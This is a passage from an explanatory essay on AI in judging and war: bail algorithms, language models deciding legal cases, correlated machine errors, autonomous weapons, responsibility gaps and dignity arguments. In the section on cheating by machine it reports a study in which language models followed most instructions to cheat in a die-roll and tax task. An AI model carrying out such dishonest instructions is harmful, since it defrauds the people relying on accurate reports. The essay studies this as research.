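It is hard to tell whether a program would make better bail decisions than judges, because courts learn whether released defendants return for trial but never learn whether jailed defendants would have. Suppose a program recommends releasing 100 people whom judges jailed. Their records resemble those of people who did return, so the program predicts that most of them would have returned too. But the judges saw these people in person and may have had good reasons for jailing them that never reached the file. Perhaps one was drunk at the hearing, or told the judge that he was leaving for Mexico. If so, the program's prediction will be too optimistic, and no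 amount of data on released defendants will reveal the error.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around part of the problem. Cases in New York reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge 80. The court knows how all of the lenient judge's 90 behaved. The program picks the ten riskiest of those 90 to jail hypothetically, which leaves 80. The researchers can then count how many of these 80 failed to appear and compare that with the strict judge's 80, without guessing what any jailed person would have done. The program did better than the strict judges in this test.

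The test shows that the program is good at choosing whom else to jail from among the people a lenient judge would release. It doesn't cover the release of defendants whom even lenient judges jail. The 41.9% figure depends on the assumption that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That may well be true, and a court could test it by releasing some of them and seeing what happens.

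Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult in the Loomis case. They asked people online with no legal training to predict, from short descriptions of 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whether each would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Individual participants averaged 62%, and when 20 of them voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67% of the time. A formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

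This result reflected badly on COMPAS, whose makers had up to 137 pieces of information about each defendant. It is weaker evidence about whether judges should use such scores, because Dressel and Farid tested no judges. The participants also learned after each guess whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. The study mainly suggests that arrests are hard for anyone to predict. A score that is wrong a third of the time could still be more accurate than a judge.

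### Language models on the bench

Predicting whether someone will miss a hearing is a small part of judging. Language models can read briefs and write opinions, so researchers have begun giving them whole cases to decide.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The model and the judges decided the same war-crimes appeal, brought by a general convicted of aiding crimes by troops he supplied. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. The experiment varied whether the precedent supplied with the case required this proof. It also varied the general's behavior. In some versions he regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the tribunal.

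The general's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to favour the sympathetic general and gave the precedent little weight. Law students in a later run gave weight to the precedent and little to the general's character, and so did GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into deciding as the judges had, and failed. They did not conclude that it was the better judge. Posner and Saran (2026) observe in the published version of *Judge AI* that most people would agree that the students the model resembled were not qualified to be judges.

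War-crimes appeals are not typical of judges' work, so for their next test, in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car-crash case that 61 federal judges had decided. An injured passenger had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half the versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a simple rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the other half the judge sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favors the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both parties lived.

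GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges gave it 52% of the time, which is about chance, since there were only two possible answers. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party on this occasion. Some older models did slightly worse than the judges, so the models' advantage is recent.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can apply law more accurately than judges do, and it avoids the missing-outcome problem because the experimenters fixed the right answer in advance. Fixing the answer is also a weakness, because, as Posner and Saran point out, a South Dakota judge who departs from it may be using discretion that the standard allows. That explanation is less convincing for Wyoming, whose rule leaves little to weigh. The experiment also covers only one of a judge's jobs. An earlier judge in the hypothetical case had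 already found the facts, so GPT-5 never had to decide which driver was lying.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, other lawyers (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Posner and Saran themselves cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models of GPT-4o's generation to pick the winner in hypothetical disputes. Some models changed their answer to the same question in up to half the cases. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that this inconsistency is a fault of older models, at least in a case with clear law and well-organised briefs.

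Criminal sentences can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. Based on this, the paper suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

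The consistency is a real advantage for defendants, whose years in prison shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. The accuracy is doubtful. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and a model always gives 8. The model is closer to the average than four of the judges, but only because it sits in the middle. If the just sentence was 5 years, the model is too harsh by 3 years, and two of the judges came closer. The model still does slightly better than the judges, who miss by 3.4 years on average. But a panel of the five judges that averaged their sentences would do exactly as well as the model, and if judges as a group are too harsh, both would be too harsh.

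Posner doubts that following the law to the letter makes a good judge. In an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks that models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges in practice. Posner and Saran add that if judges' departures from formal law help the law to develop and the public to accept it, a perfectly obedient machine would endanger the rule of law. In that case, some of the 48% of answers that the experiment counted as errors were not errors. Whether step 1 of the argument holds in courts depends partly on whether judges' departures have these benefits, which more testing won't settle.

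### One error, thousands of times

Step 3 is the claim that nothing else about using the machine does enough harm to cancel the gain. The studies of bail and sentencing counted decisions one at a time, so they missed harms that appear only when one machine makes all of them.

Suppose a state's judges decide 100,000 bail cases a year and get 10,000 wrong, for all sorts of reasons. A program replaces them and gets only 8,000 wrong, all because it treats a hearing that somebody missed while in hospital as an attempt to escape. The state now jails fewer people by mistake, but nearly all of those people have been seriously ill. A sick defendant who draws a harsh judge may draw a kinder one next time, whereas the program would rule against that defendant every time, in every courthouse in the state.

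Defenders of automation can reply that errors with a single cause can be fixed together. Once somebody notices the hospital problem, an engineer can correct it everywhere by the following week, but nobody can correct several hundred judges that quickly. Judges' errors aren't independent either, since judges often share a background and its prejudices.

This is a good reply when somebody can notice the problem. In bail cases it may be hard to notice, because people the program wrongly jails never get the chance to show that they would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues could check their program only because strict and lenient judges had handled similar cases. If one program decided every case, that variation would disappear and the check would no longer be possible. A court could preserve the variation by leaving a random sample of cases to judges, though some decisions would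 then be worse.

In war, the enemy also looks for flaws that machines share. A paint pattern that makes one drone mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher will cause the same error in every drone with the same software. An update may not fix the flaw until the next battle.

### Cheaper wars and faster ones

A weapon that spares soldiers' lives may make it easier to start a war. Müller concedes that autonomous weapons make military action politically easier, particularly action short of war, and that they make it easier to keep a small war going for a long time. Sparrow also worries about this.

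Both also say that it isn't specific to autonomy. A remotely piloted drone keeps its pilot just as safe, and Müller observes that people have complained about weapons that act at a distance since at least 1139, when a Church council banned the use of crossbows and archery against Christians. Kyle Bogosian, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that banning autonomous weapons would therefore change little, since governments that wanted to protect their soldiers would use remote-controlled machines. This is less convincing because every remote-controlled machine needs an operator and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Without those limits, an army can send out many more machines.

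Müller's overall verdict depends on how much less bad autonomous weapons would make wars and how much more likely they would make them. If the weapons cut the deaths in each war by 30%, wars would have to become about 43% more frequent to cancel the gain. Nobody knows either number. Müller expects the risk of war to rise only in the short run, until the other side has the weapons too, but some countries will never be able to afford them. He also says the consequences would "certainly be bad" if the weapons became cheap and easy to get. Conroy reports that fighters in Ukraine, Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar have adapted AI-enabled drones that anyone can buy. Most of these drones may be far from fully autonomous, but they are widely available, whereas Müller had in mind weapons closely held by three great powers.

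Speed creates a different danger, because machines can escalate a crisis before people can intervene, even if nobody makes an error. Bogosian sees no reason to expect machines to make tense situations less stable, because armies will adopt them only if they are at least as good as people at avoiding errors. But avoiding errors would not prevent this kind of escalation. For example, two navies might sensibly program their unmanned boats to aim back at any boat that aims at them, and to fire if it keeps aiming for three seconds. If one boat turns to avoid a fishing net and its gun happens to swing towards the other, both could be firing three seconds later, as designed, and other boats could join in before either admiral can intervene. Two human crews might have shouted at each other for ten minutes instead, giving the admirals time to act.

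Navies could reduce this risk by writing rules that make the machines respond more slowly, or by allowing machines to fire at incoming missiles but not at the ships that launched them. But each navy gains from being slightly faster than the other. People on both sides of the debate still argue almost entirely from imagined cases like this one, because there is no publicly known crisis in which two opposing militaries both put machines in charge.

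### People who can say no

Robots follow orders more closely than soldiers do. Müller counts this in their favour, but it is an advantage only if the orders are good. A government that wants its army to fire on protesters needs thousands of people to comply, and sometimes they refuse.

Arkin's own evidence shows how often people hold back. He cites S.L.A. Marshall's interviews with American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his figures. Arkin presents the low firing rate as a failure of training, but the people in the enemy positions would not have seen reluctance to kill as a failing.

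One reply is that soldiers refuse unlawful orders far too rarely. The men in the Iraq survey who would not report a comrade for killing an innocent person probably would not have defied a general. A robot could do better if its software made it reject unlawful orders and record who gave them. Arkin has worked on such software, but one of the objections he lists to his project is that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse.

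Soldiers' reluctance to fire on protesters matters more than how well robots are engineered. A soldier can refuse an order, but the people who control a robot's software decide which orders it carries out, and a government planning a massacre would change the software first. More accurate targeting makes this worse, because a government can then single out a protest's organisers and leave everyone else unharmed.

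Some judges have also declined to convict under laws they thought wicked, or have read a harsh statute more narrowly than its words allow. Others have used the same freedom to protect their friends. A court that replaced its judges with a model like GPT-5 would lose both kinds, and both would have counted as making errors in Posner and Saran's experiment.

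## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

When a soldier kills an enemy who is surrendering, a court can try the soldier for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom the court should try when a machine does the killing. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has recognized the surrender, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks that a court could not fairly convict anybody and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

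A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the term for learning machines of every kind, including lifts and toy dogs. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
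2. A person can fairly answer for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
3. The people who programmed an autonomous weapon lack this control and knowledge.
4. So does the commander who sends it out.
5. The weapon cannot answer for the death either, because nobody can punish it.
6. So it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons.

Matthias would not have drawn this conclusion, because he thought people could no longer do without learning machines. He wanted morality and law to adapt to the responsibility gap.

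Sparrow defends step 1 as the least that people owe their enemies. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, they die like vermin, and their relatives never learn who was responsible or why. He adds a practical reason: courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify the criminals. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody can answer, but he objects to weapons that make this normal, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

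### Why learning is supposed to matter

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For a more complicated machine, the operating manual establishes the same division. Operators learn from it how the machine will behave, which gives them control over the machine and therefore responsibility for what it does.

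A machine that learns can behave in ways that no manual describes. In an ordinary program, somebody wrote every line, and a competent reader can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, which nobody can read like a list of rules, so its makers have to try inputs and see what comes out. Some machines also keep learning at work by trial and error, so they have to make errors to improve. Matthias gives the example of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, which should learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference there and stop doing so afterwards. If they leave an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an expensive meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since they left the factory.

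The manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts perform almost perfectly. Matthias dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee that a lift won't make an error. Much of the later dispute is about whether he was right to dismiss them.

An army could freeze a weapon's software after testing, which would keep it the same as the version tested and stop the weapon from learning in the field. But the army still couldn't interpret what the weapon's neural network had already learned.

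Sparrow thinks that a weapon's programmers may have warned the army about its limitations, and that its choices become less attributable to them as it learns from experience. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander's orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it does. Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for artillery shells that land off target, and that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery for the same to hold. His argument therefore applies to future weapons that choose targets for reasons of their own, not to the Phalanx or the Harpy.

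An army could dock a machine's wages or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks this would punish the machine only if it suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough for people to feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, agree that it would be absurd to hold today's machines responsible, though they don't rule out that later ones might feel pain.

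### Answering for a risk

Most critics reject step 4. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but thinks a commander has enough of it. On his definition, she controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where she gave a certain order, and would not happen if she didn't give it. She therefore doesn't control whether the drone bombs one particular column, because it might have flown past. But she does control the risk that it will bomb somebody it shouldn't, because that risk exists if and only if she launches the drone. Himmelreich thinks this makes her at least partly responsible, provided she had a real choice. If her superiors left her none, the responsibility may lie with them. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that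 the chain of command already distributes responsibility between a weapon's creators and its users' civilian and military superiors.

If Himmelreich is right, the commander needs the sort of statistics that Matthias dismissed. A commander who knows that one strike in 200 hits the wrong vehicle can't say which strike it will be, but she can decide whether the mission is worth that risk.

Armies already treat commanders this way. Himmelreich quotes the US Army's rule that commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", even though soldiers are less predictable than shells. But a soldier who commits a crime can also stand trial, and a drone can't, so the comparison doesn't account for the share of the blame the soldier would have carried.

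Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Kony wanted those killings, but Simpson and Müller think a person can also be responsible through negligence, as when someone gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone.

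Lauwaert and Oimann argue that responsibility does not require control once an action is under way. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist, he is responsible even though he could not control the car, because he knew the risk and chose to drive anyway. Philosophers call this approach "tracing" because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice.

The driver and the negligent teacher should not have taken the risks they took. Suppose instead that the driver has had no seizure for ten years, takes his medication, and has his doctor's permission to drive. If he has a seizure and injures a cyclist, he owes her an explanation and probably an apology, but few people would call him guilty. A commander who launches a well-tested drone after careful checks is more like this careful driver. She has to answer for taking the risk, but she may not be to blame for a death the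 drone causes.

This leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Sparrow's. If people know what kinds of mistakes a weapon makes, whoever accepts the risk can be held responsible, and if nobody knows, launching the weapon is reckless. A killing is blameless only if everyone took proper care and the risk was worth taking.

### Three teams and an ambulance

Suppose an army has a drone that searches for rocket launchers and fires at any it finds. Engineers wrote the software, a government office tested and approved the drone, and a commander and her staff planned the mission. One evening the drone destroys an ambulance with a long ladder on its roof and mud covering the red crosses on its sides.

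| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The software mistook one civilian lorry in 2,000 for a launcher, and they had told the testers so. They had never seen an ambulance with a ladder on its roof. | They could have collected more pictures, but had no reason to look for that one. |
| Testing office | Pilots doing the same job made more mistakes than the drone, and no better software existed. | It could have refused approval, and the army would have gone on using pilots. |
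| Commander and staff | The hospital's ambulances used a road 20 kilometres away. A bridge on that road had just collapsed, but nobody had told them. | They could have kept the drone on the ground, and the launchers would have fired on a town. |

Each team could have prevented the strike, but none of them was careless. Simpson and Müller compare such cases to the collapse of a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to a standard, officials must set the standard and check the work, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of a weapon, provided that it exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as the technology allows. The testing office would therefore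 be to blame if it had skipped its comparison with pilots and with other software.

Other small changes to the case would make somebody blameworthy. The engineers might have noticed the problem with ladders and left it out of their report, or the staff might have received news of the collapsed bridge and not read it. And if the same drone destroyed another ambulance carrying a ladder the following week, everyone involved would have had reason to expect it.

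An inquiry is needed to find out which of these things happened. Lauwaert and Oimann describe the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An assistant had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was badly designed. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. The three teams behind the drone would probably all say they had done their jobs properly. Without records of what the drone detected and what each team knew, an army could pass off ordinary negligence as a responsibility gap.

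A pilot might have made the same mistake in the same mud, and a court might have excused him, but he could have told the ambulance crew's families what he saw and why he fired. After the drone strike, the commander can explain why she launched the drone, and the engineers may be able to reconstruct what its software detected, but nobody can say that they fired because they thought the ambulance was a launcher.

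### Paying, explaining and taking the blame

Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm whether or not they were at fault. Simpson and Müller point out that this kind of liability implies no blame. A drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even though it was right to sell the drug. Matthias observes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, the public bears the loss and nobody is at fault.

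A legislature could likewise make the army pay for every civilian its drones kill. The families would get money, and the army would have a reason to reduce its drones' errors. But this would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill, because a rich army could treat the payments as a routine expense.

A commander could also accept responsibility in advance by signing a statement before each mission. This would do more for the families, because they would know whom to ask for an explanation. She would also have a good reason to learn the drone's error rate before she signed. But signing can't make her guilty, just as offering to serve his brother's prison sentence doesn't make a man guilty of the burglary.

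Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, thinks that people who use autonomous weapons remain responsible for what the weapons do. He regards this as an objection to the weapons, because their users would bear the blame, and perhaps the punishment, for acts they could neither control nor predict. Sparrow ends with a similar dilemma. Holding a commander responsible for deaths she didn't control is unfair to her, but if nobody answers for them, that is unfair to the dead. A law could avoid most of this unfairness by requiring her to explain every death but punishing her only for her own carelessness.

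Such a law might leave the public angry. Himmelreich reports that the philosopher John Danaher identified a "retribution gap", in which people want a wrongdoer punished but there isn't one. Compensation doesn't satisfy that desire. The problem can be serious even if nobody deserves punishment. In the ambulance case, people who want someone punished may accept the punishment of the most junior person whose name they know.

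Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that a responsibility gap would matter much morally. People hold one another responsible partly to prevent a wrong from happening again, and an engineer may be able to do that by correcting the software. People also do it to affirm the victim's worth, but Lauwaert and Oimann think a funeral can do that instead. They are right about prevention, as long as the engineer can find the fault. Their argument about funerals is less convincing, because the victim's family never doubted his worth. The family may want the army that killed him to acknowledge it, and somebody has to do that on the army's behalf.

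Himmelreich also hesitates to call gaps bad in themselves. He defines a gap as a case in which something that can act but can't bear responsibility does a thing for which a person would have been responsible, and nobody is responsible for it. This definition includes the actions of animals, as he notes. If a bear kills a hiker, nobody is responsible, and most people find this sad without thinking that anyone has wronged the hiker. Drones differ from bears because people send them, which is why the families look for someone to answer for the ambulance and can usually find someone.

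### A judge who allegedly left a ruling to AI

A court order normally has a judge's name on it. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued the state judge who had been handling his case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The man argued that the ruling was not a judicial act, because she had unlawfully delegated it. He also argued that she had no immunity because, by delegating all of her decision-making, she had acted in the clear absence of jurisdiction.

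A federal judge in Nevada, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. She reasoned that issuing rulings is a normal judicial function, the dispute centred on a case before the state judge, and nobody had alleged that the events took place outside the state judge's chambers. The man had cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro ruled that the state judge would be immune even if the allegation were true, without deciding whether the judge had used AI or whether judges may let AI decide cases. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who quotes the decision in Reason, notes that a litigant can still raise such an objection in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

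If the allegation were true, there would be no responsibility gap, because a judge who issues an AI's ruling without thinking about it knows what she is doing and could easily do otherwise. The law protects her from lawsuits because judges who feared being sued by losing parties might decide cases timidly. Legal liability is therefore a poor guide to moral responsibility, since immunity can protect people who are to blame and strict liability can make blameless people pay.

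An appeal may be more useful to the losing party than damages, because it can overturn a bad ruling without proof that the judge was at fault. If a program jailed defendants with no judge involved, a defendant might still appeal, but there would be no judge to discipline, so any complaint about misconduct would have to be against the officials who put the program in charge.

### Cheating by machine

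People might also behave worse when a machine acts for them, if they feel less responsible for what it does. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and, for each one, earned the reported number in cents, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it.

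In the first study, of 597 people, 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who had to tell the program exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. The figure fell to about 50% when people trained the program by choosing an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. In a second study, of 801 people, everyone except the group that reported for themselves could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

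The dial's design makes the result look worse than it is. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But random choices would also have put only about 14% at maximum profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, between a third and a half of the cheats chose maximum profit, which is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial.

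Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions were to cheat, and there was no clear evidence that people told the machine to cheat more often. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of it and people to declare 85.0%. The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. GPT-4 and three other models, all now old, followed about 60% to 95%.

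Participants cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling it out. Using a machine instead of a human agent did not by itself make them much more dishonest. No participant had a dial for instructing a person, so a vague request to a human assistant might be just as tempting, and the stakes were only a few cents. Still, the finding is a reason to make commanders give specific orders. A commander who only turns a dial towards "effectiveness" can tell herself that she never chose to endanger ambulances. Having to list the kinds of vehicle a drone may attack, and the error rate she will accept, would make her aware of what she is choosing.

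### Could a law close the gap?

The responsibility gap is an objection in principle, because making a drone more accurate would not make anyone responsible for the ambulances it still destroyed. But a legislature can do a lot to address this objection, which is not true of many objections in principle.

A law could require a named officer to review the drone's error rates before approving each mission, and to explain any civilian deaths afterwards. It could also require the army to keep records, submit to an independent inquiry, and pay the victims' families without waiting for proof of fault. If a state passed such a law and its courts enforced it, Sparrow's argument would have little force against weapons whose mistakes people understand. If a state won't pass one, or keeps its inquiries secret, the argument is a good reason to oppose its autonomous weapons, even if they are accurate.

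If nobody did wrong, nobody is guilty under any law. Societies already accept this when floods or stray shells kill people, and it is hard to see why a drone that kills fewer civilians should be held to a higher standard. Some people would still object to a drone strike even if an officer had answered for it, the engineers had explained it and the army had compensated the families. They object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, and finding someone responsible would not resolve that objection.

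## Dignity and the decision to kill

Suppose a machine picks out and kills an enemy soldier, and any careful human soldier would lawfully have done the same. Many people think the machine's decision still wronged him, and they usually say it violated his dignity. By dignity they mean a standing that every human being has, which forbids treating them as mere things. Defenders of this objection give different reasons for it, and those reasons rule out different weapons.

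### A duty that only a person can carry out

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues from the law of war. A philosopher of technology who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The law allows killing in war only when somebody has judged that the target is lawful and that the harm to civilians is not excessive.
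2. A commander may hand this duty of judgment only to another person who can answer for it.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything.
4. So no machine should use lethal force unless a person has judged that particular use to be justified.

To support step 1, Asaro describes the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. He thinks that applying this guidance takes interpretation, unlike applying the rules of chess. A civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and serve one side against the other. For example, a soldier who sees a farmer digging beside a road at night has to work out whether the farmer is burying a bomb or clearing a drain.

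Asaro would require a person to make the decision to kill even if a machine measurably outperformed people, and would have the machine advise soldiers instead of replacing them. His case therefore rests on more than how well machines can interpret.

The argument therefore depends on step 2, and Asaro's legal evidence for it is weak. He points out that the law of war presupposes human fighters, but its drafters had no other kind to consider. The first traffic laws also presupposed human drivers, and few people consider that a reason to ban self-driving cars. Asaro needs a moral reason why people may not delegate this judgment. Sparrow's argument about responsibility offers one, but a law that held an officer responsible would largely address it.

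Asaro applies his standard to people as well. He wants whoever makes the decision to have time, training and enough information. He writes that somebody who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

### The target as data

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013, when he was the United Nations' expert on extrajudicial killings. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can target properly from whether they should. His answer to the second question comes to this:

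1. Everyone has a right to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual, including an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully kill.
2. A machine does not understand what a life is, and registers its target only as data.
3. So a machine that decides to kill somebody treats that person as an object to destroy.
4. So it violates the person's right, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

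Step 2 doesn't distinguish machines from people as well as it seems to. An artillery crew firing at a map reference has far less information about the people there than a drone with a good camera does. A rifleman who shoots at an enemy uniform is also matching a pattern, and Heyns accepts that the law lets commanders target people by category.

Heyns adds that the victims of a machine cannot appeal to their enemy's humanity. In practice, people under shellfire can't either, but Heyns replies that until now the hope of mercy has never been completely ruled out. Haiden (2025), in the essay *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, points out that an army could build a robot that stopped shooting whenever people threw down their weapons. Surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to a soldier, who might torture his prisoners.

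Heyns makes a better argument by comparing autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to laws that require judges to sentence everyone who meets certain criteria to death, because no judge considers whether this particular person has to die. The objection applies even to a prisoner whom a judge would have sentenced to death anyway. Similarly, whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance, and in the abstract, that certain kinds of people will die.

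The comparison isn't exact, since a court has a prisoner in custody and plenty of time, but it draws attention to the choice to spare someone, which the discussion of data leaves out. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require them to kill every one they see. A weapon that attacks everyone it recognises as a fighter operates as if killing them were required.

### The chance to hold fire

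The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus doubts that killing by machine violates the target's dignity, but thinks that something valuable is lost all the same. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, defends what he calls the Argument from Human Agency:

1. Killing an enemy fighter may be permissible when it would still be better to spare him.
2. A soldier who is about to fire can spare him, out of pity or mercy.
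3. An autonomous weapon will fire once it has selected a target.
4. So replacing soldiers with such weapons takes away something of value, and needs a strong justification.

In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged American bomber. It was a lawful target, and shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. But he didn't want to fire and, as Heyns recounts, escorted the crew to safety.

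An army could program its drones to leave crippled bombers alone, and a crew like the one spared in 1943 would survive. If the argument is about how many people receive mercy, better software could partly address it. It would be harder for software to spare someone for a reason no programmer had thought of. But the discretion that lets soldiers spare people also lets them shoot people they should have spared.

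Leveringhaus doesn't claim that his argument justifies a ban. Enemy fighters have no right to mercy, so he accepts that the loss of human agency could be worth bearing if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons.

### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. To count against autonomous weapons, this needs a premise about why reasons matter:

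1. Killing someone is justified only if whoever decides to do it acts for the right reasons, such as protecting other people from attack.
2. A machine does not act for such reasons, whatever its program calculates.
3. So a killing that a machine decides on is unjustified, even if the target was a lawful one.

Hooker would reject step 2, because he thinks a machine that can routinely explain its behaviour does act on reasons. Haiden suggests that critics are actually objecting to machines' lack of consciousness. A sophisticated weapon might deliberate at length about the value of human life, and risk its own destruction to protect it, without feeling the weight of any decision. If so, the objection would not apply to a conscious machine.

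Step 1 is more doubtful. Leveringhaus describes two traditions in the ethics of killing. One, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, focuses on the killer's intentions. The other is based on whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On that view, the killer's state of mind doesn't determine whether the killing was permissible.

A soldier might fire where his sergeant points without ever thinking about it. If he kills a lawful target, we may think worse of him than of a comrade who agonised over the same shot, but he does not seem to have wronged the dead man any more than the comrade would have. If his shot is wrong under step 1, so is much of what soldiers ordinarily do.

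A defender could say that the sergeant had the right reasons and that this is enough, but then a commander's reasons for launching a drone may be enough too.

### If bombs are acceptable, why not robots?

According to the parity objection, if bombs and shells do not violate dignity, autonomous weapons do not either. Leveringhaus imagines an operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. Nobody may ever know why it killed one soldier and not the man beside him. An autonomous weapon that attacks one fighter rather than another seems no worse, since in both cases the victim died because he was a combatant in the wrong place.

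Critics might reply that the mortar operator at least understands what death is and risks his own life. Leveringhaus responds by citing the NATO pilots who bombed Serbia during the Kosovo war. They flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs over coordinates they had received, and went home. He doubts that they were thinking much about the value of human life. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do.

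A mortar operator doesn't choose which soldier dies, but somebody has decided to attack that position at that time, with some knowledge of who is there. When a drone searches a district for six hours, nobody has made such a decision about the people it finds in the fifth hour. The commander decided only that it should attack anyone who turned up and fitted a description. This is the best reply to the parity objection because it doesn't depend on how far away the killer is, how much he reflects, or what the target looks like to a sensor.

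The reply is also an argument against some older weapons, particularly landmines. Most people object to mines because they maim children, so a fairer test is to imagine a mine that explodes only under enemy soldiers. It would still kill people whom nobody had decided to attack, perhaps years after the person who buried it had left. Someone who sees nothing wrong with this mine, beyond what is wrong with any weapon, has little reason to object to an accurate autonomous drone. Asaro accepts that mines, along with certain guided missiles and automatic defences, are precursors of the weapons he wants to ban.

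The table shows what each argument implies about some hard cases.

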